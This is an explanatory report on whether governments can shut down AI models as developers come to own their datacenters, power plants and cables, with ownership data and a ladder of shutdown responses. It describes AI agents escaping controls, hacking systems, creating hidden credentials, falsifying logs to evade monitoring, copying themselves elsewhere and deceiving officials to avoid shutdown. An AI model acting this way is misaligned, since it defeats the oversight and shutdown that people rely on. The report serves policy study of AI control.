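# Can governments still halt AI when developers own the power, cables and datacenters?

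## What it takes to halt a training run or a deployed model

Artificial intelligence models run on chips in datacenters, which draw electricity from power plants and exchange data over fibre-optic cables. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model could therefore act on this infrastructure as well as on the company that made the model. For example, it could order an electricity utility to cut the power or a network carrier to drop the connection. This approach depends on someone other than the AI company owning the power plant and the cable, but AI developers and the cloud companies that host their models increasingly own both.

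Halting a model here means stopping a training run or a deployed model and keeping it stopped, whether by order, by disconnection or by cutting the power. People disagree about how developers' ownership of the power, cables and datacenters affects a government's ability to do this. Some think the state loses leverage when no independent utility or carrier stands between it and the developer. Others think one large owner with fixed assets is easier to stop than many small ones. Still others think ownership matters much less than the law, the speed of events and the number of copies of the model.

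### Training, weights and inference

An AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. Developers train the model with software that feeds it an enormous quantity of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights whenever it makes a mistake. The finished model is stored as a file of weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. Running the model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

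Frontier developers train the most capable models. The main stage of training lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Some developers own their chips and others rent them. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier run involves around 10^26 calculations. The final run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

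Equipment on that scale is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits. These sites draw as much power as small cities and take up to two years to go from empty land to operation. A government therefore has a fairly short list of sites where the next frontier run could happen, and because the run lasts for weeks, it has some time to act. Satellite images show the building and its cooling plant, but not what program the chips are running on a given day.

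What a government would have to shut down also changes as datacenters and training runs grow. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size every month, so a run that was once at the frontier would now be one job among many there. The largest future runs may outgrow any single site. Ostrovsky expects that developers who need more power than one plant can supply will join several datacenters by fibre and train across all of them. Such a run would occupy more sites, but it would also depend on the cables between them.

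Inference does not always require a big datacenter. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, described in its *Kimi K3*, for anyone to download. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda, so it fits on a two-terabyte drive. Eight high-end chips in one server are just enough to run it, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the release notes of a program for serving models. Most inference does take place in big datacenters, and a company with millions of customers needs many such servers, but somebody who wants to run a single copy in secret can do so without a big datacenter.

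Less capable models need even less hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though it cautioned that small models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in practice. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them once they are published. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index.

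In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities that a government may need. Once a dangerous model exists, the ability to restrict training matters much less. They judge that shutting down an AI system confined to datacenters is technically fairly straightforward, but they are unsure that any method would work on one that has spread across personal computers.

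### The ladder of responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), sorts the possible responses to an out-of-control AI into six levels. Cutting the power is the highest level because it is the least precise and most costly response. The paper is about loss of control, when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, and it covers models in use in the United States rather than models in training.

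First, the developer or the deployer (the company that has put the model to use) has to monitor the model and notice when something is wrong. This fails if the model conceals its activity or if no human is watching carefully enough. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a monitoring system at OpenAI now reads the written reasoning of the company's AI agents and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after agents escaped their intended controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. It believes the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

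On rung 2, the developer or its cloud provider revokes the agent's credentials (the passwords, tokens and accounts that let it into other systems) or voluntarily takes the agent off the network. But an agent may hold credentials that no human knows about. Colgan and colleagues report that agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators.

Rung 3 is shutting down the model itself. Only the developer can do this, and only on servers it controls, so copies on anyone else's servers keep running.

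The datacenter's operator can go further and shut down the whole facility (rung 4). But the operator may be unwilling, impossible to reach, or compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, though it would take time.

Rung 5 is compelled network disconnection, which involves more parties than the earlier rungs. These include transit providers, which carry traffic between networks; internet exchanges, where networks meet; and colocation operators, which rent out space in shared datacenters. The government would have to reach every party with a path to the machine, since one missed path leaves the agent connected. The legal powers to do this are ill-suited, untested or both.

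The last option is for a utility, a grid operator or the government to cut the electricity supply, but then either backup power keeps the building running or the agent keeps running on computers outside American jurisdiction. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the power both quickly and lawfully.

They expect the top rung to matter only when less disruptive responses have failed. The developer might be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible might not agree in time that control had been lost. Multiplying the probabilities of these failures as if they were independent would be a mistake, because a capable adversarial system would try to cause all of them at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would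 otherwise order a shutdown.

Their example is deliberately modest. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared datacenter. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent, so the developer cannot shut it down. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. It feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing, and it starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The agent runs in an identifiable building, but the harm it causes is not a civilisational emergency that would lead officials to set the law aside.

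Some AI agents may be able to re-establish themselves elsewhere before anyone can detect them and order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown would probably not work on such agents and exclude them from their analysis.

If a training run's weights have not left the site, there are no copies elsewhere, and stopping the job or shutting down the building stops the model. The upper rungs then apply to one or a few known facilities. They are still blunt, since the same building may also be serving customers unconnected to the run.

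*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies "intervention levels" that run from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act. An intervention's level does not determine how broad its effect is. At the network level it can block a single address or sever many connections, and at the infrastructure level it can disconnect one chip or an entire datacenter. Every level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with technical control over the switch, and an intervention owner may not be the developer. A government therefore needs to know who can operate the particular switch it wants to use.

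### Vertical integration and the missing intermediary

Vertical integration means that one company owns, or controls by long contract, several of the layers it depends on (here power, networks, datacenters and models). A government can order an outside utility, network carrier or cloud provider to cut a developer off, but where the developer owns the layer, the government has to order the developer itself.

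For each rung, the table lists the parties that Colgan and colleagues name and those that would remain if the developer ran its own model and owned every layer beneath it.

| Response | Separate owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | Developer |
| 2. Credential revocation, voluntary disconnection | Developer, cloud provider | Developer |
| 3. Model shutdown | Developer | Developer |
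| 4. Facility shutdown | Datacenter operator | Developer |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Developer for its own cables and sites; other networks where its traffic leaves them |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | Developer for its own power plant; utility for whatever the site still takes from the grid |

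When developers own their infrastructure, governments can no longer turn to an intermediary to revoke credentials or shut down a facility, and the same is at least partly true of disconnecting it from networks and the grid. Shutting down the model itself never involved an intermediary. Full integration is hardest to picture for networks, because a model that serves the public must eventually exchange traffic with someone else's network.

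Real arrangements fall between the two columns. A developer may rent from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that owns very large datacenters and sells computing to others. Or it may rent from a rival. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, as the owner of the Colossus 1 datacenter and Anthropic as its user, so a government that wanted to stop Anthropic's work there could order either company. Control by contract also removes fewer outside companies that a government could order than ownership does. If a developer has bought a power plant's whole output for twenty years, a separate company still runs the plant with its own staff.

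A developer's ownership of power, cables and datacenters only affects the models it runs itself. In the Brown scenario, the agent ran on capacity leased by a different firm, and the intermediaries would be there no matter how many power plants the original developer owned.

### What a credible halt requires

To halt a model, a government needs knowledge, legal authority, a means of stopping it, speed, a way to verify that it has stopped, and the will to act. Lacking any one of these can make the others ineffective.

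Officials need to know both that something is wrong and where the model is running. For a frontier training run, the location is usually the easier of the two to establish. Barnett and colleagues write that finding the hardware running a rogue model that has spread could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Feldgoise and colleagues add that officials must know where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to contact them.

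To halt a training run or a deployed model, a government needs legal authority over the party that can shut it down. The power to give orders to AI developers does not automatically extend to colocation companies or utilities, or vice versa.

Halting a training run or a deployed model requires a technical method that works. Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it. A developer or operator can prepare by maintaining a shutdown capability, which is a tested way of stopping a model. Without one, officials may have the right to order a halt but find that nobody knows how to carry it out cleanly.

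How quickly a government must act depends on what it is trying to stop. An order that takes a week would still prevent most of a three-month training run, but it could be too slow for a model that is trying to escape. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) notes that disconnection by court order could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere. A file of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, crosses a ten-gigabit-per-second link in about 21 minutes, which is less than the half hour OpenAI gives its responders to rule out a false alarm. Closed models may be larger or smaller, and a developer can limit how much data leaves its servers, but court proceedings take longer than minutes. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even faster switches would help only a little at most if AI capabilities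 jump suddenly, since people may not recognise the danger until it is too late.

Verification means outsiders can confirm that the model has stopped and stayed stopped. This is easy when a datacenter has no power, but much harder when it is still running and its owner promises that it has dropped one particular job. Barnett and colleagues suggest inspections, continuous monitoring and classifying a site's workload from external measurements, and they warn that software monitoring may be easier to subvert. Once a model's weights are published, no one can realistically confirm that every copy has stopped.

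A halt also requires someone willing to order it, and engineering helps less with this than with the other requirements. A halt costs the developer revenue, and *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, accuses AI companies of explaining away each warning sign instead of taking models offline. Officials also have reason to hesitate, because shutting down a datacenter can cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. The more a switch shuts down, the more certain an official will want to be before using it.

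## How much AI developers own

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI own large fleets of datacenters, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Even the companies with the most datacenters buy most of their electricity from other suppliers. Google has gone furthest towards owning undersea cables, and OpenAI and Anthropic have announced none.

Owning, contracting and renting give a company different amounts of control. The owner of a power plant decides whether it runs. A company that contracts for the plant's output has a claim to the electricity but doesn't control the plant. A tenant pays to use a building or a set of chips for a limited time. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for whole campuses designed around their needs. These look more like long contracts than ordinary renting, so the table below counts them as contracts.

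### Datacenters

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It found that Google had the most, largely because of the TPU, a chip Google designs itself. Much of the five companies' capacity serves other companies' models. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory (Google DeepMind), its other products and its cloud customers. Amazon and Microsoft have laboratories too, but these appear much less advanced than Google's and Meta's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For a government that wants to halt a frontier model, Amazon and Microsoft matter mostly because they rent computing capacity to other developers.

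OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, supply most of OpenAI's computing, and Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI probably used more computing than any other developer at the end of 2025, the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are rough estimates, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

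The largest sites show the same split. Amazon owns the biggest in Epoch AI's database, at New Carlisle in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. The site's computing equipment draws 1,037 megawatts (MW), about as much as a city the size of San Diego. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns near Memphis, is second at 946 MW. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, is third at 824 MW. The database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026.

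Before SpaceX acquired it, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, was the only major company specialising in AI that owned most of the computing it used. It has since begun renting out computing too. Anthropic took over all the capacity at Colossus 1 in May 2026, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX give it access to up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, interprets the agreements as allowing either side to end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March 2027 for the second. SpaceX could then evict Anthropic without any government order, whereas a company that owns its site has no landlord to evict it.

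Developers that own a lot of computing capacity also rent some. Meta has cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, Google rents from SpaceX, and Microsoft signed a $17.4 billion agreement with Nebius, a smaller cloud company, for capacity in New Jersey. Epoch AI's count of owned capacity also includes sites that developers share with outside investors, who hold part of some SpaceXAI datacenters and will hold part of Hyperion, a very large site that Meta is building.

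Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows how a company can commit to a great deal of infrastructure and own little of it. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). In an amended filing in November, it put its total commitments for computing and infrastructure at about $900.9 billion (Hong, 2026, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*). Its commitment to Google's cloud was about $121.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

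Anthropic has begun to bypass the cloud companies, though it mostly leases rather than buys. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build datacenters with Fluidstack, a British company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described this as the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly. The filing calls the approach Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the chips separately and has them installed there. The first such datacenter opened in 2026. In August the Australian investment group Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will build more of them. Macquarie's funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own Theseus, and Anthropic will be its tenant.

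These arrangements can divide one site among several firms. At Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in New York state, a company called AI XPV Platform owns the chips, Fluidstack leases the buildings and Anthropic is the likely user, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026). At River Bend in Louisiana, Lockwood lists a 15-year lease from Hut 8, a financial guarantee from Google and 330 MW from the utility Entergy. An official who wanted to stop a model at either site could approach several outside companies.

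OpenAI has moved in the same direction, again mainly as a tenant. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus in southern Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). By comparison, OpenAI's whole computing fleet drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The lease lasts 20 years, and Nvidia is backing the financing for the first half of the campus (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). In November, Pike County (2026) published draft terms that name SB Energy as the developer and OpenAI as the tenant of up to seventeen buildings.

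OpenAI may come to own a datacenter in Georgia. It plans to build one in Effingham County for $20 billion, according to Van Brimmer (2026), in *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center*. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, gives a higher cost for what appears to be the same project, and a capacity of 3.2 GW. In November OpenAI promised to cover electricity costs at future American campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, so it evidently expects to own some. But a company can build a datacenter, sell it to investors and lease it back.

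### Power

Most datacenters still get their electricity from the public grid. On-site plants at American datacenters could generate only about 2 GW in mid-2026, whereas the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have a power capacity of 19.6 GW, including cooling. Utilities sometimes add equipment for a single large customer. In March 2026, for example, Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of energy storage contracts for the utility DTE Electric to help power an Oracle datacenter (S&P Global, 2026).

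Hyperscalers also contract for the output of particular power plants. In 2025 they contracted for more than 40 GW of solar power, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Such a contract usually determines who pays for the electricity without changing the physical connections. The solar farm feeds the grid and the datacenter draws from it, so cancelling the contract would not shut down either one.

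The large nuclear deals are also contracts to buy power, and they do not give Microsoft or Amazon ownership of the reactors. In 2024 Constellation, the largest operator of American reactors, announced that it would restart a unit at Three Mile Island and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. In 2025 Talen Energy agreed to supply Amazon with up to 1,920 MW from its Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania.

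Developers more rarely buy an energy company outright. Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and datacenters together, for $4.75 billion plus assumed debt. Such a purchase puts the power company's staff and projects under the same management as the AI models.

The fastest change is in on-site generation. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counts 59 American datacenter projects with plans for about 90 GW of on-site generation, more than a quarter of all planned datacenter capacity in the country. Companies have announced 92% of this since the start of 2025. They mainly want to save time, because a grid connection can take up to seven years in the busiest part of Virginia.

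Most of the 90 GW does not exist yet. About 2% is running, 1% is under construction and 36% has permits. The other 60% has only been announced or is in early planning. Thomas expects roughly 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

Other counts are higher. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted about 114 GW of on-site gas power planned worldwide in March 2026, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By August its total was 126 GW, though Fortune (2026) warned that this included "phantom projects". Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants, counted 189 GW in the United States alone in mid-2026, according to Human Progress. Only about 30% of proposed American gas plants have historically started operating. If that rate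 held for Thomas's 90 GW, 27 GW would be built, more than ten times what runs today.

An AI company doesn't necessarily own the power plant at its datacenter. SpaceXAI's datacenters around Memphis come closest to full ownership. In June 2024, when the local utility was going to take years to supply power, xAI brought in mobile gas generators from VoltaGrid, and its first chips were running by early September. By mid-2026, Colossus 1 and 2 had 1,498 MW of gas turbines in operation, three quarters of the on-site power then running at American datacenters. Thomas attributes these turbines to xAI.

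At Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas, one of the Stargate sites that OpenAI develops with partners, the models, datacenters and power supply belong to different companies. Vantage Data Centers is building the campus for OpenAI, and Oracle made the power deal with VoltaGrid. In November 2026 Texas gave VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 MW (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). VoltaGrid's earlier permit, for 709 MW, had covered less than half of what the campus needs. OpenAI's models there will therefore run on private power that OpenAI does not own, and a government could still order a separate company to cut it off, though that company would be VoltaGrid rather than a regulated utility.

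Other companies are building on-site power plants for Meta. Williams, a pipeline company, is building two 200 MW gas plants for Meta's datacenters in Ohio. In El Paso, Enchanted Rock will build 366 MW of small generators for Meta, which will be disconnected from the grid for their first five years. Thomas names Amazon as the company behind GW Ranch in Texas, where Pacifico Energy plans to start with a 1,300 MW gas plant, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Behind-the-Meter Power Generation Increasingly Prevalent at U.S. Data Centers*.

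Hong reports that Anthropic has committed $3.4 billion to buy 1.7 GW of gas generators, the largest direct investment of this kind by an AI company. The seller, OnePWR Solutions, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar, and they should be available within two years. In its other power deals, Anthropic mostly promises to pay rather than buying equipment. Some of these deals last 20 years and pass the full fuel cost on to Anthropic without a cap, according to Global Data Center Hub, and in one case Anthropic guaranteed up to $500 million of a datacenter landlord's own power contract.

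### Networks

Content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, used almost three quarters of the world's international bandwidth in 2024, according to TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026). Their share was at least 80% on routes across the Atlantic, across the Pacific and within Asia. These figures measure use, and a company can use a cable by investing in it, buying a pair of its fibres, or leasing capacity from someone who has done either.

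*A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) counts only cables that content providers have invested in. It listed 20 in 2017 and lists more than 60 now. Google has a stake in about 30 cables, according to Fierce Network's *Subsea cables become a hotbed of AI network activity*. *Building Tomorrow’s Internet* (Brodsky, 2026) explains that leasing stops making sense once a company has enough traffic on a route, because investors in a new cable get their capacity at cost. New cables worth more than $16 billion should enter service between 2026 and 2029, though some may never get built. Hyperscalers have a part in over two thirds of all planned cables, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era*.

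AI developers usually share ownership of cables with other companies. Google's first investment was in Unity, a consortium cable across the Pacific that opened in 2010. Microsoft and Meta share Marea, between Virginia and Spain, with the cable operator Telxius, and Meta's partners in 2Africa include Vodafone, Orange and China Mobile. Google later started building cables alone, and it owns Curie (California to Chile), Dunant (Virginia to France), Equiano (Portugal to South Africa) and Grace Hopper (New York to Britain and Spain). Meta plans a loop around the globe called Waterworth, and Amazon has announced a cable from Maryland to Ireland called Fastnet.

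On land, the hyperscalers rely more on carriers. Lumen, an American fibre company, has large deals with Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft for city and long-distance routes. Mauldin's list covers only these four companies. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the networks of their cloud providers and of ordinary carriers. SpaceXAI's parent company has satellites.

### Company by company

| Company | Datacenters | Power | Long-distance networks |
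|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned; some rented from SpaceX | Grid and contracts; agreed to buy Intersect | Owned (Dunant, Equiano) and shared |
| Microsoft | Owned; some rented from Nebius and others | Grid and contracts (Three Mile Island) | Shared (Marea) |
| Amazon | Owned | Grid and contracts (Susquehanna) | Shared; Fastnet planned |
| Meta | Owned, partly with investors; some rented from Google and CoreWeave | Grid and contracts; suppliers build its on-site plants | Shared (2Africa); Waterworth planned |
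| SpaceXAI | Owned, partly with investors | Owned on-site turbines, with outside suppliers | Satellites owned by its parent |
| OpenAI | Rented; Ohio campus contracted | Through landlords and their suppliers | Rented |
| Anthropic | Rented; dedicated sites contracted | Contracted; 1.7 GW of generators on order | Rented |

Only SpaceXAI resembles the single owner that people worried about vertical integration usually imagine, and it used the least computing of the five developers that Epoch AI compared.

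### Chip factories, pipelines and permits

None of the seven companies manufactures its own advanced chips. Google designs the TPU, but TSMC of Taiwan manufactures it, along with Nvidia's chips. A government with influence over TSMC could therefore delay new datacenters, but it could not stop a running model this way, because installed chips would keep working.

Gas plants depend on pipelines, which the developers do not own either. In its filing, Anthropic warns investors to expect more competition for "the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity" as other datacenters turn to gas. Oracle and OpenAI plan 2.45 GW of on-site fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico, but the state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied them. Thomas expects the site to miss its 2027 opening date.

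Every plant also needs permits, and states differ in how they grant them. Ohio approves on-site plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for the 400 MW gas plant on which most of its deliveries to Microsoft depend. After SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, the site became the subject of lawsuits and a congressional inquiry over whether the company had skirted the Clean Air Act, but the turbines kept running.

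Texas had issued permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power at datacenters by November 2026. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during the campaign that she would pause all datacenter permits until the state had new safeguards. A pause would hold up projects still waiting for a permit, but VoltaGrid already has its permit for Stargate Frontier.

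## The case that ownership weakens the state

Several writers worry that governments are losing power over technology companies, partly because the companies control so much infrastructure. Applied to halting AI, the strongest form of the argument goes like this:

1. Governments often stop wrongdoing by ordering a third party with no stake in it to withhold something the wrongdoer needs.
2. A developer that owns its datacenters, power plants and cables needs fewer third parties.
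3. A developer that owns all of them controls both the dangerous model and the ordinary means of stopping it.
4. If that developer refuses an order, stalls or lies about what its chips are doing, the government has nobody else to turn to and no independent records to check.
5. A company that runs infrastructure the country relies on can also bargain with the government, because shutting it down would hurt many other people.

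This argument is a reconstruction, and no writer it draws on makes all of it. Steps 1 to 4 draw mainly on legal scholars and on researchers who study computing power as a tool of AI policy. Step 5 draws mostly on critics of corporate power, few of whom are thinking about halting a model.

### Enforcement through third parties

Step 1 is an old idea in law. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examined the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. These gatekeepers are not the main beneficiaries of the misconduct, so they have less reason to resist the government. For example, airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and banks must keep records and act against illicit payments. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo) describes a more demanding arrangement, in which companies must reserve the right to inspect their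 business partners and must pressure or punish any that break the rules.

Governments have used the same approach online. According to a review by Movius (2007), Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?* argued that states keep control of the internet by coercing local intermediaries. Goldsmith and Wu added that "governmental controls need not be perfect to be effective". Censorship may succeed if it stops most readers, but halting a model is harder because one surviving copy can defeat the purpose. *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) finds that states increasingly assert their sovereignty through the internet's physical and technical infrastructure, at what he calls "points of control".

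### What the government loses

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposing that compute providers, the companies that supply developers with computing power, should help enforce AI rules. A provider can already ration or cut off a customer's access, though Heim and colleagues think the US government would need new legal powers to make providers halt a training run. From its records of billing, electricity use and traffic between machines, a provider could probably work out whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computation the job has used. It could not check finer details, such as the training data, without seeing the customer's code and data.

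An outside provider gives the government a second party that can stop the model and a second source of information about what the model's developer is doing. Suppose a developer promises to end a training run but secretly continues it, labelling the work as customer inference. A cloud company's records might expose the lie. If the developer owns the datacenter, it holds those records itself, and if it also generates all its own electricity, it holds the meter readings too. The government would then need inspectors, its own instruments or an informant inside the company.

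Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both gain from rapid progress in AI. They recommend more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly antitrust action to limit the closest partnerships. They would also apply the rules to computing that a company supplies to itself, so a developer could not escape them by building its own datacenters. They think integration makes oversight harder, but they do not think it puts a developer beyond the state's reach.

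Their examples also raise a problem for step 1, because the cloud companies are not neutral. Heim and colleagues describe Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's ties to Anthropic as close partnerships. Google has a reason to resist disconnecting a customer as large as Anthropic. An electricity utility or network carrier usually has less at stake in any one model. A government therefore probably loses a more independent ally when a developer replaces its utility than when it replaces its cloud provider.

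How much the loss matters depends on how often a developer would refuse an order and how often a third party would then obey. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would refuse one order in ten and that its utility would then cut the power four times out of five. In that case, 2% of attempted halts would fail with the utility involved, compared with 10% without it. More generally, if the developer refuses with probability *r* and the third party then complies with probability *c*, removing the third party raises the failure rate from *r*(1 − *c*) to *r*, an increase of *rc*. The government therefore loses very little if developers almost always obey or if third parties almost never do.

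### Leaving the grid to avoid political control

Most developers that build their own power plants do so to save time, but at least one advocate of private power also wants to put datacenters beyond politicians' reach. In *Tech Companies Need a Hedge Against Worrisome Grid Politics*, Fisher (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, urges technology companies to consider private electricity systems with no connection to the public grid. He writes that having no connection means "freedom from political meddling". The risks he wants companies to guard against include a future president who tries to cut off datacenters' electricity.

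Fisher worries about a populist backlash over electricity bills and does not discuss dangerous models. But a datacenter that a president could not disconnect for populist reasons would be just as hard to disconnect in an AI emergency. Federal regulators do not seem inclined to require datacenters to connect to the grid. Laura Swett, who chairs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, called the choice "a business decision", according to Axios' *AI boom drives clash over grid power vs. going it alone* (2026).

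Others want governments to keep the ability to cut a datacenter's power. *Infrastructure Risk*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, urges cities to reserve a binding right in their energy approvals to reduce or temporarily shut off that power in an emergency. The institute has in mind heatwaves and other threats to residents' electricity supply.

### Un-unpluggability

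Oliver Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, where officials asked whether they could unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Sourbut calls the difficulty of shutting a system down "un-unpluggability" and describes six properties that contribute to it. Enough of any one of them can make a system very hard to unplug. Ownership, which is not one of the six, could plausibly strengthen most of them.

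| Property | Why the system is hard to unplug | What owning infrastructure might add |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | It gains power faster than people can react | Expansion without waiting for suppliers |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its power or harmful aims in time | Fewer outsiders with records of its activity |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | Private generators and cables as well as public ones |
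| Dependence | Removing it would damage other things people value | More services running on one company's equipment |
| Defence | It has weapons, cyber capabilities, propaganda or legal protection | An owner with more money to fight an order |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Little, since copies can run on anyone's machines |

Robustness has the clearest connection to ownership. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw, and Sourbut notes that they plan for somebody cutting the power, whether by accident or on purpose. A datacenter with its own turbines and batteries as well as a grid connection is more reliable for customers, and for the same reason it is harder for a government to turn off. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers competing for customers have good commercial reasons to make their systems robust. They have similar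 reasons to make them fast-growing and widely relied upon.

Sourbut also asks who the "we" doing the unplugging would be. People who depend on a system for their livelihoods or comforts have a reason to oppose its removal, so even a government that can switch it off may face organised resistance.

### Bargaining power

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political consultancy Eurasia Group, gives the best-known account of technology companies as rivals to the state. In 2021 he wrote that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, a claim that The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* quotes and disputes. By 2025, in an essay excerpted by The Living Library, he wrote that this sovereignty increasingly extends to the physical world. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer points out that governments rely on the companies' cloud systems, datacenters and satellites.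 He also argues that no government can move fast enough to rein in the few companies able to build advanced AI.

The AI Now Institute makes a more economic argument. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *Artificial Power*, warn that the companies' power goes well beyond their market share and is redirecting the country's energy infrastructure towards AI. The institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that spending on datacenters ties the wider economy to the industry's success. Seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a collapse in AI would hurt investors far outside the industry. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes a growing sense in the US government that AI is "too strategic to fail".

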